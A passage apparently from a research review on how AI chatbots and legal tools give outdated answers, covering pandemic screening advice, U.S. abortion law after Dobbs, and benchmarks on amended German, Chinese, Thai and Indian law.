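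To decide whether an answer is outdated, it is better to use the rule in force where the patient lives than the best evidence. A published rule changes on a particular day, while evidence builds up gradually and experts weigh it differently. The rule doesn't settle whether the answer is good medicine. The argument for using the evidence is that a rule can lag behind it. The Europeans justified their change partly with an American series published in 2022, in which none of 407 women with swollen nodes on one side and nothing suspicious in the breast turned out to have cancer. By early 2023 a well-read radiologist in Milan could reasonably have thought that the society's own rule was behind the science. The Maryland radiologists graded by clinical judgment, which allows for that kind of view.

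Even in the United States, testers need to choose carefully which guidelines to judge a reply against. The university also points out that the CDC endorses the guidelines of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening, and that these "don't recommend waiting". The panel's breast screening recommendations at the time dated from 2016, before there was a COVID-19 vaccine. The case for calling the reply outdated rests on the Society of Breast Imaging's revision. Some later tests avoid this problem by choosing one body's guidelines in advance, as *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* does with the Task Force's.

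ChatGPT could have avoided the error by giving the source and date of the advice. The sentence "In 2021 the American Society of Breast Imaging suggested waiting four to six weeks" was true in February 2023 and is still true. A woman in Toronto or Milan could also have seen from it that the advice came from another country.

### Tests on other pandemic advice

There is less evidence on isolation, masks, boosters and travel, and some of it shows a different fault. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* compared chatbot replies with doctors' replies to patients' questions. On COVID-19 treatment, the doctors mentioned Paxlovid, an antiviral drug available since December 2021, and ChatGPT did not. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's September 2021 cutoff may be the reason. If so, the model missed a treatment that was too new for its training text, much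 as GPT-2 had missed lockdowns, rather than repeating an old rule.

*Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?* gives a contrary result for GPT-3.5, whose training text reportedly ended in January 2022. On 18 October 2023, doctors asked the model 15 questions about common vaccine worries, covering doubts about whether vaccines work, fear of side effects and cultural objections. Two physicians checked the replies against American vaccine guidelines and found them highly accurate and up to date. Answers to such questions do not usually change in 21 months, so the result is reassuring about vaccine safety advice but is little evidence about short-lived rules.

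The main findings of two broader tests are also overall grades, which a single outdated rule barely changes, as the 88% in the Maryland study shows. *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0* compared the two versions' COVID-19 information with the World Health Organization's and found the newer version more accurate and clearer, with room for improvement. *Medical knowledge of ChatGPT in public health* used multiple-choice questions and rated ChatGPT's knowledge of the pandemic and vaccines as adequate. It also concludes that ChatGPT could provide "the latest information on public health". Good marks on a multiple-choice test don't support that conclusion, because a model can know a great deal about a virus and still give an isolation period that is a year out of date.

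A simple, direct test would ask a model about each rule in the first table, with search switched off, and compare its answers with the rules in force in each country on the day of the test. It would also have to record whether the model added that the rule might have ended, since "ten days" and "ten days as of 2021, so check" are very different answers for someone who has tested positive.

### Why the training text gave so little warning

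Public health advice from 2020 and 2021 is mostly in the present tense: wear a mask, stay six feet apart, wait four weeks. It usually could not include an end date because nobody knew one. The Society of Breast Imaging's first document did show signs of doubt, using the word "consider" throughout and closing with a note that new data might change its advice on follow-up and assessment.

Such signs easily get lost as advice passes from one page to another. Kindelan (2021) kept the condition about not delaying care when she reported the guidance for ABC News in *What women need to know about mammograms, COVID-19 vaccine*. On an undated patient page, CRH, an American hospital, gives the advice more firmly, telling patients to try to book screening before the first dose or at least four weeks after the second. A model trains on all of these versions. If the short, firm ones outnumber the careful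 original, as they probably do for most health advice, the model is more likely to produce a short, firm answer.

Newer training text helps less than one might expect, because old pages often stay online after a rule is dropped. Some hospitals corrected theirs. Duke Health's *New Guidance for Scheduling Your Screening Mammogram and COVID-19 Vaccine or Booster* (Geiger, 2022) told patients in August 2022 that the wait was no longer needed. But CRMC's *COVID-19 vaccines and mammograms*, another undated hospital page, gives the four-to-six-week advice as current. In January 2024, almost two years after the American reversal, Orlando Health's *Should You Wait To Have a Mammogram After a Vaccine?* (2024) said researchers still disagreed. As *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* points out, retraining corrects a model only if enough of the new text reflects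 the new guideline.

Suppose a developer's training text, gathered in 2023, includes 1,000 pages about mammograms after COVID-19 vaccination. Of these, 800 date from 2021 and advise waiting to have the mammogram, and 200 are later and advise against waiting. If the pages carry no dates, the model has no particular reason to prefer the newer 200. If its answers mirrored the pages, it would recommend waiting four times out of five, even though its training text ran more than a year past the change. Real models don't copy proportions this neatly, and developers can weight sources or correct answers in post-training. Still, a cutoff later than the change doesn't guarantee that a model will give the current answer.

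The number of people writing about a rule is also a poor guide to whether it still applies. Mentions can decline while the rule is still in force, as tweets about forgotten masks seem to have done in late 2020. A rule can also lapse quietly and leave behind a large body of text from the months when many people were arguing about it.

A person who returned in 2023 from two years at sea would probably ask whether masks were still compulsory on planes. The models' training text gave grounds for the same question, since it described pandemic rules as a response to an emergency and recorded officials changing them. But to infer that a rule had probably ended, a model also needed the current date, and ChatGPT's standard warning about its cutoff did not identify the kinds of rule most likely to have lapsed.

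The most recent changes in the first ChatGPT's training text would also have misled it, because the rules were getting stricter at the point where that text ends. In June 2021, according to *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of how Americans responded to official mask advice, the CDC said vaccinated people could go without masks indoors. By September, with the Delta variant spreading, the agency was again recommending masks regardless of vaccination.

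## Abortion law after Dobbs

America's pandemic rules lapsed one by one over more than two years, but the federal right to abortion ended on a single day, 24 June 2022, when the Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Any answer given after that date that treats the right as current is therefore outdated. The correct answer is harder to state, because the ruling left the matter to the states, and several have changed their laws more than once since.

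### What Roe, Casey and Dobbs decided

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to privacy protects a woman's decision to end a pregnancy. States could restrict abortion more as the pregnancy advanced, but they could not ban it before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. Doctors usually put viability at about 24 weeks.

*Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept the right to abortion and the viability line but replaced Roe's trimester rules with a looser test. A state could regulate abortion before viability unless its law imposed an "undue burden", meaning a substantial obstacle for a woman seeking an abortion. Under this test the Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour waiting period and struck down its requirement that married women notify their husbands.

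*Dobbs* began with a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks. Lower courts ruled for the clinic that challenged it, and the Supreme Court reversed them in June 2022. Five justices voted to overrule both *Roe* and *Casey*. Chief Justice John Roberts voted to uphold the Mississippi law but would have dropped only the rule against banning abortion before fetal viability, leaving women a reasonable opportunity to choose. Three justices dissented. Courts now judge abortion laws under the federal Constitution by rational-basis review, the most lenient test. A law survives if legislators could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate interest, and the majority counted respect for prenatal life at every stage as one.

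The justices disagreed about how to read a Constitution that never mentions abortion. The majority asked whether the right was "deeply rooted" in the country's history, and found that 28 of the 37 states had made abortion a crime at every stage by 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment. The dissenters replied that the men who ratified it did not see women as equals, that the amendment defines rights in general terms so that their meaning can develop, and that women had come to rely on Roe. Supporters of the ruling say it returned a moral question to voters, and opponents say it took away a fundamental right. Whichever side is correct, an answer that treats Casey as current law is outdated, and even someone who thinks the Court got Dobbs wrong needs to know that a federal judge in 2023 would not apply Casey.

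### Fifty state answers

Before the ruling, the answer to "Is abortion legal?" was yes, until viability, almost everywhere in the country. The details varied because a state could require a waiting period or a parent's consent. In September 2021, Texas got around the viability rule with a limit of about six weeks that private citizens enforced through lawsuits.

Dobbs overturned Roe without setting a new national rule on abortion. As Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed in a separate opinion, the ruling did not outlaw abortion throughout the United States. Some states already had "trigger" laws that banned abortion once Roe was overturned. Encarnación and Metaxa's *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?* counted twelve states with a total ban in effect and nine with no limit by stage of pregnancy.

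State law has also kept changing. Wisconsin's clinics stopped providing abortions after Dobbs because of an 1849 law, and resumed in September 2023 after a judge read that law more narrowly. In July 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled that newer legislation had made the old ban unenforceable (NewsBusters, *Meta AI’s ROE-bot Sides with Pro-Aborts Again After Wisconsin Ruling*, 2025). Florida limited abortion to 15 weeks in July 2022 and then to about six weeks in May 2024. The positions below for Louisiana and Georgia come from Salon's *AI’s abortion misinformation problem* (2026), a commentary that reports the views of abortion-rights advocates.

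| State | Law after Dobbs | "Legal until viability" would be |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Total ban | Outdated |
| Louisiana | Ban at all stages | Outdated |
| Georgia | Legal until about six weeks | Outdated |
| Florida | 15 weeks, then about six weeks | Outdated |
| Wisconsin | No clinics from June 2022 to September 2023, then legal again | Outdated at first, roughly right later |
| Pennsylvania | Legal until 24 weeks, with restrictions | Roughly right |
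| New Jersey | No limit by stage of pregnancy | Too strict, as it was before Dobbs |

A model can be wrong about federal law and still give a woman in Pittsburgh the right week limit for an abortion. Its explanation would be outdated, because Pennsylvania's own law now sets the limit and the state's legislators could lower it. A model whose training text ended in 2023 might correctly tell a woman in Miami that the Court had overturned Roe, but give her a 15-week limit that Florida had since replaced.

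### SCOTUSblog's fifty questions

The training text for the first version of ChatGPT ended nine months before the Dobbs decision, so the model would probably have described Roe as current law. The Court had agreed in May 2021 to hear the Mississippi case, so the text could include the challenge to Roe but not the outcome. But OpenAI could have added the ruling in post-training, and the absence of such a famous decision is the sort of gap its staff would have noticed first.

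There seems to be no published test from late 2022 or 2023 that counted ChatGPT's answers to whether Americans had a constitutional right to abortion. The tests described here also include no dated transcript from those months in which it calls Roe current law. With so many users, somebody must have asked, so transcripts may well survive. The question would have fit naturally among Abels's 40 claims for PolitiFact, but her article mentions no claim about abortion.

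*No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell* (Romoser, January 2023) reports how ChatGPT answered 50 questions from SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court. It got 21 right and 26 wrong, and the other three answers were true but incomplete or potentially misleading. The site deliberately left out current cases and controversies because ChatGPT had limited knowledge of events after 2021. That was fair to the chatbot, but it also removed the questions most likely to draw an outdated answer, including any about abortion law after Dobbs.

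Many of the errors were unrelated to the training cutoff. ChatGPT wrote that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, when she was in the majority. It also wrote that Congress had impeached a Justice James F. West in 1933, but no justice has ever had that name.

ChatGPT gave an outdated answer to one question even though the model contained the newer fact. When asked how many justices Donald Trump had appointed, it said two, which was true until Amy Coney Barrett joined the Court in October 2020, eleven months before the training text ended. Romoser at first suspected that the text did not cover her, but ChatGPT corrected itself when prompted with her name. The same could happen with Roe in a model trained well after 2022, since the training text contains half a century of writing that treats the decision as good law.

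The best indirect evidence on whether the first ChatGPT's account of abortion law included *Dobbs* is its summary of the Court's Second Amendment decisions. Romoser rated that summary tepid but accurate. Two years later, in SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment*, Ed Bershitskiy repeated the test and noted that the 2023 summary had left out *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. The Court decided *Bruen* on 23 June 2022, one day before *Dobbs*, and replaced the test that most lower courts had been using for gun laws. The model's account of abortion law therefore probably lacked *Dobbs* too. SCOTUSblog had accepted a gun law summary that was seven months out of date, which shows how easily a grader can miss such an omission.

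Bershitskiy tested three newer OpenAI models in March 2025. GPT-4o got 29 questions right, o3-mini 36 and o1 45. Although o1 scored highest, it gave the outdated answer that the Supreme Court had not adopted a formal ethics code. The Court adopted one in November 2023. GPT-4o was the only model to mention the code, and it also described Bruen accurately, either because its training text was newer or because it looked the answers up.

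### Two legal research tools that applied Casey after Dobbs

The clearest record of an AI system presenting overturned abortion law as current comes from a test of software sold to lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports how three products answered 202 legal questions in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, both from Thomson Reuters. All three search a legal database and write an answer from the results, a design the companies had advertised as a way to avoid made-up answers.

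One of the questions was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" Since Dobbs, it no longer applies under the federal Constitution. The answer from Ask Practical Law AI was that the standard applies when a court assesses state regulation of abortion before viability. It cited three articles from its own database, all of which discuss the reversal of Roe and Casey, and one of which mentions the overturning of Roe in its title.

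Lexis+ AI also presented the undue burden test as good law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned, and relied on that decision's account of *Casey*. Its list of sources marked *Reynolds* with the symbol for a case that is still valid. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed and was still valid would have missed the error.

Magesh and colleagues count both replies as hallucinations, a label they apply to any false statement and to any citation that does not support the claim. Both replies are outdated, since the test was the law for thirty years. Both tools could search for sources, so a training cutoff can't fully explain the errors. The articles Practical Law cited contained the current law. The model may have relied on the much larger body of older text in its training data. Magesh and colleagues raise that possibility for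 legal questions in general, but they could not examine the products' inner workings.

Two answers are too few to estimate an error rate. The Lexis+ AI reply came from a trial run before the researchers had drawn up their list of questions, and they left it out of their results. The undue burden question was the only one on the final list that they had run on a tool before registering the list publicly, so they may have kept it because a tool had failed on it. Its wording also makes errors more likely because it implies that the standard still applies somewhere.

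The wider results suggest that these failures were not isolated. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw's tool 42% and Ask Practical Law AI about 20%, and the three hallucinated on between 17% and 33%. The audit found that 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers involved a source that did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong jurisdiction or court or had been overruled. The figure was 34% for Practical Law and 23% for Westlaw.

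Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching a car for a driver's identity papers as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool several times repeated a point from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool suppresses citations to cases carrying a warning flag. If so, a lawyer reading the answer would not see the citation that could reveal the problem.

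The tests used the products as they were in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) includes a test question on whether Casey's test still controls in 2026, with three sample answers written by hand to show how scoring would work. A "yes" that cites Casey passes a check on whether the source exists and is relevant, but fails on current law. A refusal to discuss a controversial subject also fails, because a clear answer is available. Full marks go to the answer that Dobbs overruled Casey and that state rules may differ.

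Taranukhin and Shwartz did not ask any model whether the Constitution protects a right to abortion. Researchers have built larger benchmarks on amended statutes and overruled precedents, but testing this one reversal would take little work. Models trained on the Pile, whose Wikipedia copy dates from March 2020, are openly available, so anyone could still ask them the question.

### A pilot test in three states

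Encarnación and Metaxa, both at the University of Pennsylvania, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which they used through ChatGPT, on abortion law in three states. Alabama had a ban, New Jersey had no limits, and Pennsylvania fell in between. They cleared the browser history between runs and compared the replies with state legal texts and with summaries from KFF, a health policy organisation, and two groups that support abortion rights, the Guttmacher Institute and the Center for Reproductive Rights.

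Six questions were based on Reddit posts. The first three asked whether a patient has to wait for a D&C, a procedure that empties the womb and is used for abortions and for other reasons, such as after a miscarriage. Only the third mentioned abortion. The fourth asked whether the state restricts ending a pregnancy. The last two asked for a full list of restrictions and requirements, and the sixth also asked for protections and exceptions.

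The researchers asked two models six questions for each of three states, three times each, and collected 108 long answers. For the first four questions, they also asked for only a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, which gave 72 short answers.

| | Alabama | Pennsylvania | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers correct | Highest share | 50% | Lowest share |
| Long answers incorrect | Fewer than New Jersey | Fewer than New Jersey | Most |
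| Long answers incomplete (of 36) | 22 | 25 | 2 |

Thirty-four percent of the long answers contained something false or misleading, and 45% left out a relevant rule. Answers to the two most specific questions had the most errors. About three-quarters of the long answers recommended talking to a doctor or lawyer, but only 11% expressed uncertainty.

Some of these figures make the answers look worse than they were. "Does a person have to wait to get a D&C in Alabama?" has no correct one-digit answer, because it depends on why the patient needs the procedure. Encarnación and Metaxa counted a reply as correct only if the model declined to answer without more information. They wanted to see whether a model would notice that it lacked a fact, so the result doesn't measure knowledge of the law. Only 19% of the sets of three long answers counted as consistent, partly because the researchers classed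 a set as inconsistent if Gemini cited different sources, even when the content matched. By that standard, none of the Alabama sets was consistent.

The only false answer quoted in the study is ChatGPT's claim that New Jersey requires a 24-hour wait between the first consultation and an elective abortion. New Jersey has no such rule, and nothing in the study suggests that it once did, so the answer is fabricated. The rule may have come from neighboring Pennsylvania, which does require a 24-hour wait.

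The pilot gives little evidence of whether models repeat outdated law, because Dobbs did not change the basic rules in two of its three states. Pennsylvania had a 24-hour wait and a limit of about 24 weeks before the decision and kept both. New Jersey had no waiting period before or after. In Alabama, the ruling turned a legal procedure into a crime for the doctor, yet the yes/no answers about Alabama were right more often than those about the other two states. Encarnación and Metaxa don't report how many of the errors repeated law from before 2022.

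The wording of the study's questions may explain why the models did worst on New Jersey. Every question asks about a wait, a restriction or a ban, and New Jersey has none, so a correct answer has to reject the question's assumption. A model that accepts the assumption will describe a restriction that doesn't exist. The answers about New Jersey were also almost never incomplete, since there was little to leave out, while Pennsylvania has a long list of conditions that the models could omit. A study could separate the effect of the wording from that of outdated training text by asking more neutral questions, such as whether abortion is legal in the state, and by covering more states whose laws have changed since 2022.

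### What ChatGPT wrote about abortion pills

Encarnación and Metaxa note that earlier studies had mostly checked medical accuracy rather than law. One of them, *Automating untruths* (McMahon and McMahon, 2024), tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with 65 questions about ending a pregnancy with pills. The questions covered how to take the two drugs (mifepristone and misoprostol), what to expect, and how safe it is to do this without a clinician. None of the 15 example questions in the paper is about whether abortion is legal.

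ChatGPT described the drug regimens and the usual side effects mostly correctly, and called the pills safe when a clinician manages the process. It called self-managed abortion dangerous, with a higher risk of complications. McMahon and McMahon consider this misinformation. They cite studies that found self-management about 96% effective with both drugs, with serious problems in fewer than 1% of cases and no significant difference in risk between self-managed and clinician-managed abortion.

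The World Health Organization had judged self-managed abortion safe by 2015 and published guidance on it in 2020, so the September 2021 cutoff does not explain ChatGPT's claim to the contrary. ChatGPT also wrote that an ectopic pregnancy, one that develops outside the womb, may result when abortion pills fail. This was never true, and neither was the New Jersey waiting period that ChatGPT invented.

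The advice to involve a clinician is a norm and is harder to classify. It conflicts with the WHO guidance but matched the rule in the United States, where the pills were legally available only on prescription when McMahon and McMahon ran their test. The exaggerated risk was a false statement of fact, and the timing of the model's training doesn't explain it.

### Newer models in 2025 and 2026

Reports on newer chatbots mostly come from campaigners and partisan outlets that tried a few questions and published the answers they disliked. In trials by opponents of abortion, the answers usually reflected current law. In *ChatGPT is aiding abortion vendors* (2026), Students for Life asked ChatGPT how to get an abortion in Alabama. It replied that abortion is not legally available there, that the penalties apply only to providers, and that traveling to another state was one option. In a 2025 trial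 described in *Read ChatGPT’s chilling instructions to young girl seeking covert abortion*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, ChatGPT called Tennessee's laws very restrictive and warned that ordering pills to the state without medical guidance was neither safe nor legal. Meta AI's answers to NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site, covered the Wisconsin ruling within days.

All three objected to something else, such as directions to groups that help women obtain pills, or Meta AI's tone in welcoming the ruling. They had no interest in showing that the chatbots got the law right, which makes their evidence on that point more believable. But each trial consists of a handful of replies at most, and the accounts don't show whether the model searched the web or answered from training alone.

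Abortion-rights advocates complain of different errors. According to Amy Merrill, whose organisation Plan C provides information on abortion pills, some AI tools take "abortion is banned in Texas" to mean that no form of abortion is available there. Women in Texas receive pills by post, she told Salon. Officials in states with bans regard such shipments as illegal, and in early 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor over one. "Is abortion legal in Texas?" and "Can I get an abortion in Texas?" therefore have different answers, and a model that treats the second question as the first gives an incomplete answer even if its information is current. The political dispute includes whether a chatbot should answer the second question at all.

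Other reports concern where chatbots send people and how acceptable their answers are, rather than superseded law. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* describes a test in which the watchdog group asked five models two questions. Some replies directed women to an anti-abortion organisation's hotline, which promotes a treatment meant to undo a medication abortion. Campaign for Accountability calls the treatment unproven. Salon also mentions a July 2026 investigation by openDemocracy, which found chatbots "nudging" pregnant women towards anti-abortion resources, and a 2025 study that rated only 65% of ChatGPT's answers on abortion acceptable. That study tested GPT-3.5, already an old model by then.

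The Guttmacher Institute, whose map of state abortion policies Encarnación and Metaxa used as a source, now words its updates so that chatbots will summarise them correctly. Kelly Baden, its vice president of policy, gave Salon the hypothetical example of a woman in Louisiana who could miss the six-week limit in Florida or Georgia because of a wrong answer. Rebecca Nall, founder of the provider directory I Need an A, has also reworded her site for chatbots and says their answers have improved since, though she gave no figures. She still advises people to skip ChatGPT and go straight to the directory.

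## Tests on amended statutes and overruled cases

Most of the evidence on abortion law consists of single replies, so it can't show how often models repeat superseded rules in general. A larger test can, if the right answer to each question changed on a known date. Legislatures often amend statutes, and every amendment takes effect on a particular day, so researchers can write hundreds of such questions.

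### 312 questions on German law

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. They used a collection of statute versions that lists the dates each was in force. They picked provisions at random from six statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act, and paired consecutive versions of each provision. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, checked whether the change affected anyone's rights, duties, deadlines or payments, and then wrote a short case whose answer was meant to depend on it. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the resulting 697 questions and kept 312. They rejected cases that came out the same under both versions, and reference answers with legal mistakes.

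Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on changes after 1 November 2024. Prior and colleagues put these to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training text ended before that date.

In one test, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. Ten days later the tenant, who can't find another home, objects by email on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is void because it is not a signed letter. Until the end of 2024 he would have been right, because section 574b of the German civil code required the objection to be in written form, which means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 the section has required only text form, a readable message that names its sender and that the recipient can keep, so the email counts. A model that tells the tenant his objection is void relies on a rule that changed seven weeks before he sent the email.

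A second Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and whether it applied the right version of them. The table shows the percentage of answers that got full marks and the number of times each model declined to answer.

| Model and set-up | Right outcome | Fully correct reasoning | Right version of the law | Declined (of 115) |
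|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, closed-book | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated statute collection | 83% | 46–50% | 73–75% | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, closed-book | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated statute collection | 83–87% | 50–51% | 70–71% | 0–2 |

Many of the questions have a yes/no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. Both closed-book scores are below that, as one would expect from outdated knowledge. The questions were chosen because the old and new rules lead to different outcomes, so a model that always applied the old rule correctly would get every yes/no question wrong. ChatGPT-5.1 didn't necessarily know the current law in the 40% of cases it got right, since it could reach the right outcome for a wrong reason, for example by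 telling the tenant that an email had always satisfied the written form requirement.

The zeros for reasoning make the models' performance look worse than it was, because full marks were hard to get. Even when given the right statutes, the models earned full marks only about half the time. On average, ChatGPT-5.1's closed-book reasoning scored about 0.2 out of 1 and Claude's about 0.1.

Claude's 24% counts the 22 questions it declined as failures. It answered about 30% of the other 93 correctly. The closed-book instructions told both models to rely only on legal texts supplied to them and to reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. The test supplied no texts, so following the instructions literally would have meant declining every question, but ChatGPT-5.1 never declined.

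One legal expert checked 192 of the automatic grades and generally agreed with them. The expert agreed less on closed-book and web-search answers than on answers from the statute collection, so the low scores in the table are somewhat less certain than the high ones.

Both models are already old. Prior and colleagues chose them for their early training cutoffs, and a model trained on text from 2026 could have all 115 changes in its training data. Repeating the test on such a model would require new questions about later amendments.

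### Web search and a dated statute collection

Web search helped Claude far more than ChatGPT. The models chose when to search, so ChatGPT-5.1 may have searched less often, but Prior and colleagues don't report how often either model searched.

A search can also return the old rule. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which outdated documents led a model to change answers it had got right without them. Larger models did better when the material stated when the old evidence stopped applying.

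With the dated collection, a program first read the date from the question (20 February 2025 in the tenant's case) and discarded every version of the law that was not in force that day. The model then named the statute it needed. In one variant, a similarity search found the six closest passages. In the other, the model picked sections from the statute's table of contents, and the program gave it their full text before it answered. The two variants scored about the same. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, even though the model could still look up the statutes.

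The test conditions favoured the program because Prior and colleagues wrote the questions from the same collection that it searched, so the provision it needed was always there. Each question also stated its dates, whereas a real tenant might write only that his landlord had just thrown him out.

Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, and Prior and colleagues used a private website, buzer.de. Models can't yet reliably compile such a database themselves. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, models that had to work out a statute's new wording from the amending instructions got it exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

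### New law applied to old cases

Courts generally judge people under the law in force when the events took place, a principle called non-retroactivity. A model with up-to-date knowledge can therefore still give the wrong answer by applying a rule that did not exist at the time.

The other 197 German questions test whether a model applies the law in force at the time of the events. In one, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol in March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order was unlawful, because the rule that lets police order the sample themselves in such cases only took effect on 24 August 2017. Another question concerns an auditor whose negligence in March 2020 cost a company 1.2 million euros. The cap on liability was one million euros then and is 1.5 million now, so applying the current cap would wrongly award the company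 its whole loss.

Prior and colleagues gave these questions to newer models. The figures below are the share of correct outcomes on the 113 questions that depend on a single provision.

| Model | Closed-book | Web search | Dated statute collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Closed-book scores fell further, to between 26% and 43%, on the 84 questions that involve several provisions at once. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower on cases from before late October 2014 than on later ones. Prior and colleagues suggest that this is because search engines favour pages about the current law. They found no significant gap in the other set-ups and describe the evidence as mixed on whether the models generally prefer recent law.

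The evidence from China is much stronger. On 1 January 2021 a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law, but Chinese courts went on applying the old statutes to many earlier disputes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, removed the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score for each case was:

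*score = (provisions for which the model and the court chose the same version) / (provisions that either of them chose)*

Suppose a court decided a dispute over a 2016 contract under two provisions of the old law. A model that names the old version of one and the Civil Code version of the other scores 1/2. If it also names a third, irrelevant provision, it scores 1/3.

All nine models averaged above 0.70 on cases governed by the Code and below 0.25 on cases governed by the old statutes, even in their strongest reasoning modes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where the old law applied, and at most 14% were the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 on the old-law cases, so it cited the Code almost every time.

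Huang and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognize the old law. They gave the models the text of 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from an earlier statute, and the models got 88% to 100% right. Every model also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the rules for moving from the old law to the new. The models could answer these questions, but they did not apply the same law and rules when deciding cases.

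Most of the models did better with a short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied to them retroactively. The reminder didn't indicate which version to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from about 0.13 to about 0.50, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.10 to 0.13. Without the reminder, more reasoning time helped most models little, perhaps because they spent it applying the Code more carefully.

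Huang and colleagues also measured entropy in four open models at the points where the models' reasoning mentioned a law or its dates. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next word and rises as it spreads its probability over more alternatives. With a fuller version of the reminder, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 0.020 to 0.450 and its entropy from 0.315 to 0.462. That fits the idea that the models normally settle on the Code too early, though entropy can't show which alternatives a model considered.

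The researchers chose equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so the results don't give the error rate a Chinese lawyer would see in practice. That rate should fall over time, as fewer disputes date from before 2021.

Tests based on old cases can also go out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law drawn from court decisions with known dates, replaces an earlier version whose answers went stale within two years of its release because some of the law behind the decisions had been amended or repealed. Models lost 0.79 points on the new version's grading scale when a repealed provision was missing from the texts they could search, and 0.25 when they read an amended provision in place of the original. Deleting repealed law to keep a database current therefore makes it less useful for old disputes.

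### Ignorance and inertia

A model can give an outdated answer out of ignorance, because its training text doesn't cover the change, or out of inertia, because it repeats the old rule even though the text covers the change. The German questions about amendments from late 2024 and 2025 mostly measure ignorance, although some of those amendments were probably public before they took effect. Measuring inertia requires a change that has been in the training text for years.

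India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 is a candidate for such a test. Specific performance is a court order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages for breaking it. Indian judges used to decide case by case whether to grant it. The 2018 Act made it the normal remedy, with listed exceptions.

In early 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, on 60 short contract disputes. Most of the disputes were based on well-known cases, with names, dates and places removed so that the assistants could not recognise them. The last ten dealt with specific relief and the 2018 changes.

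| Subject (ten cases each) | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity and consent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful purpose | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge and frustration | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific relief and the 2018 changes | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The assistants scored lowest on the last group, getting 70%, 60% and 50% right. John and colleagues attribute this to "precedent overfitting", in which the models fall back on the old rule because decades of judgments under it outnumber the newer ones. They present this as a hypothesis, since they could not see the training text or what the assistants retrieved.

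The table gives it little support. Every assistant's score drifts downwards from the first subject to the last, and each gets only one fewer case right in the 2018 group than in the group before it. The same drop occurs at the damages group, which John and colleagues treat as settled law. The later subjects may just be harder.

Ten cases is also a very small sample. By a standard calculation, seven right out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 89%. Not all ten depend on the amendment, either. John and colleagues label one, on a rule from the Contract Act of 1872, as a control, and another rests on a 1954 Supreme Court decision.

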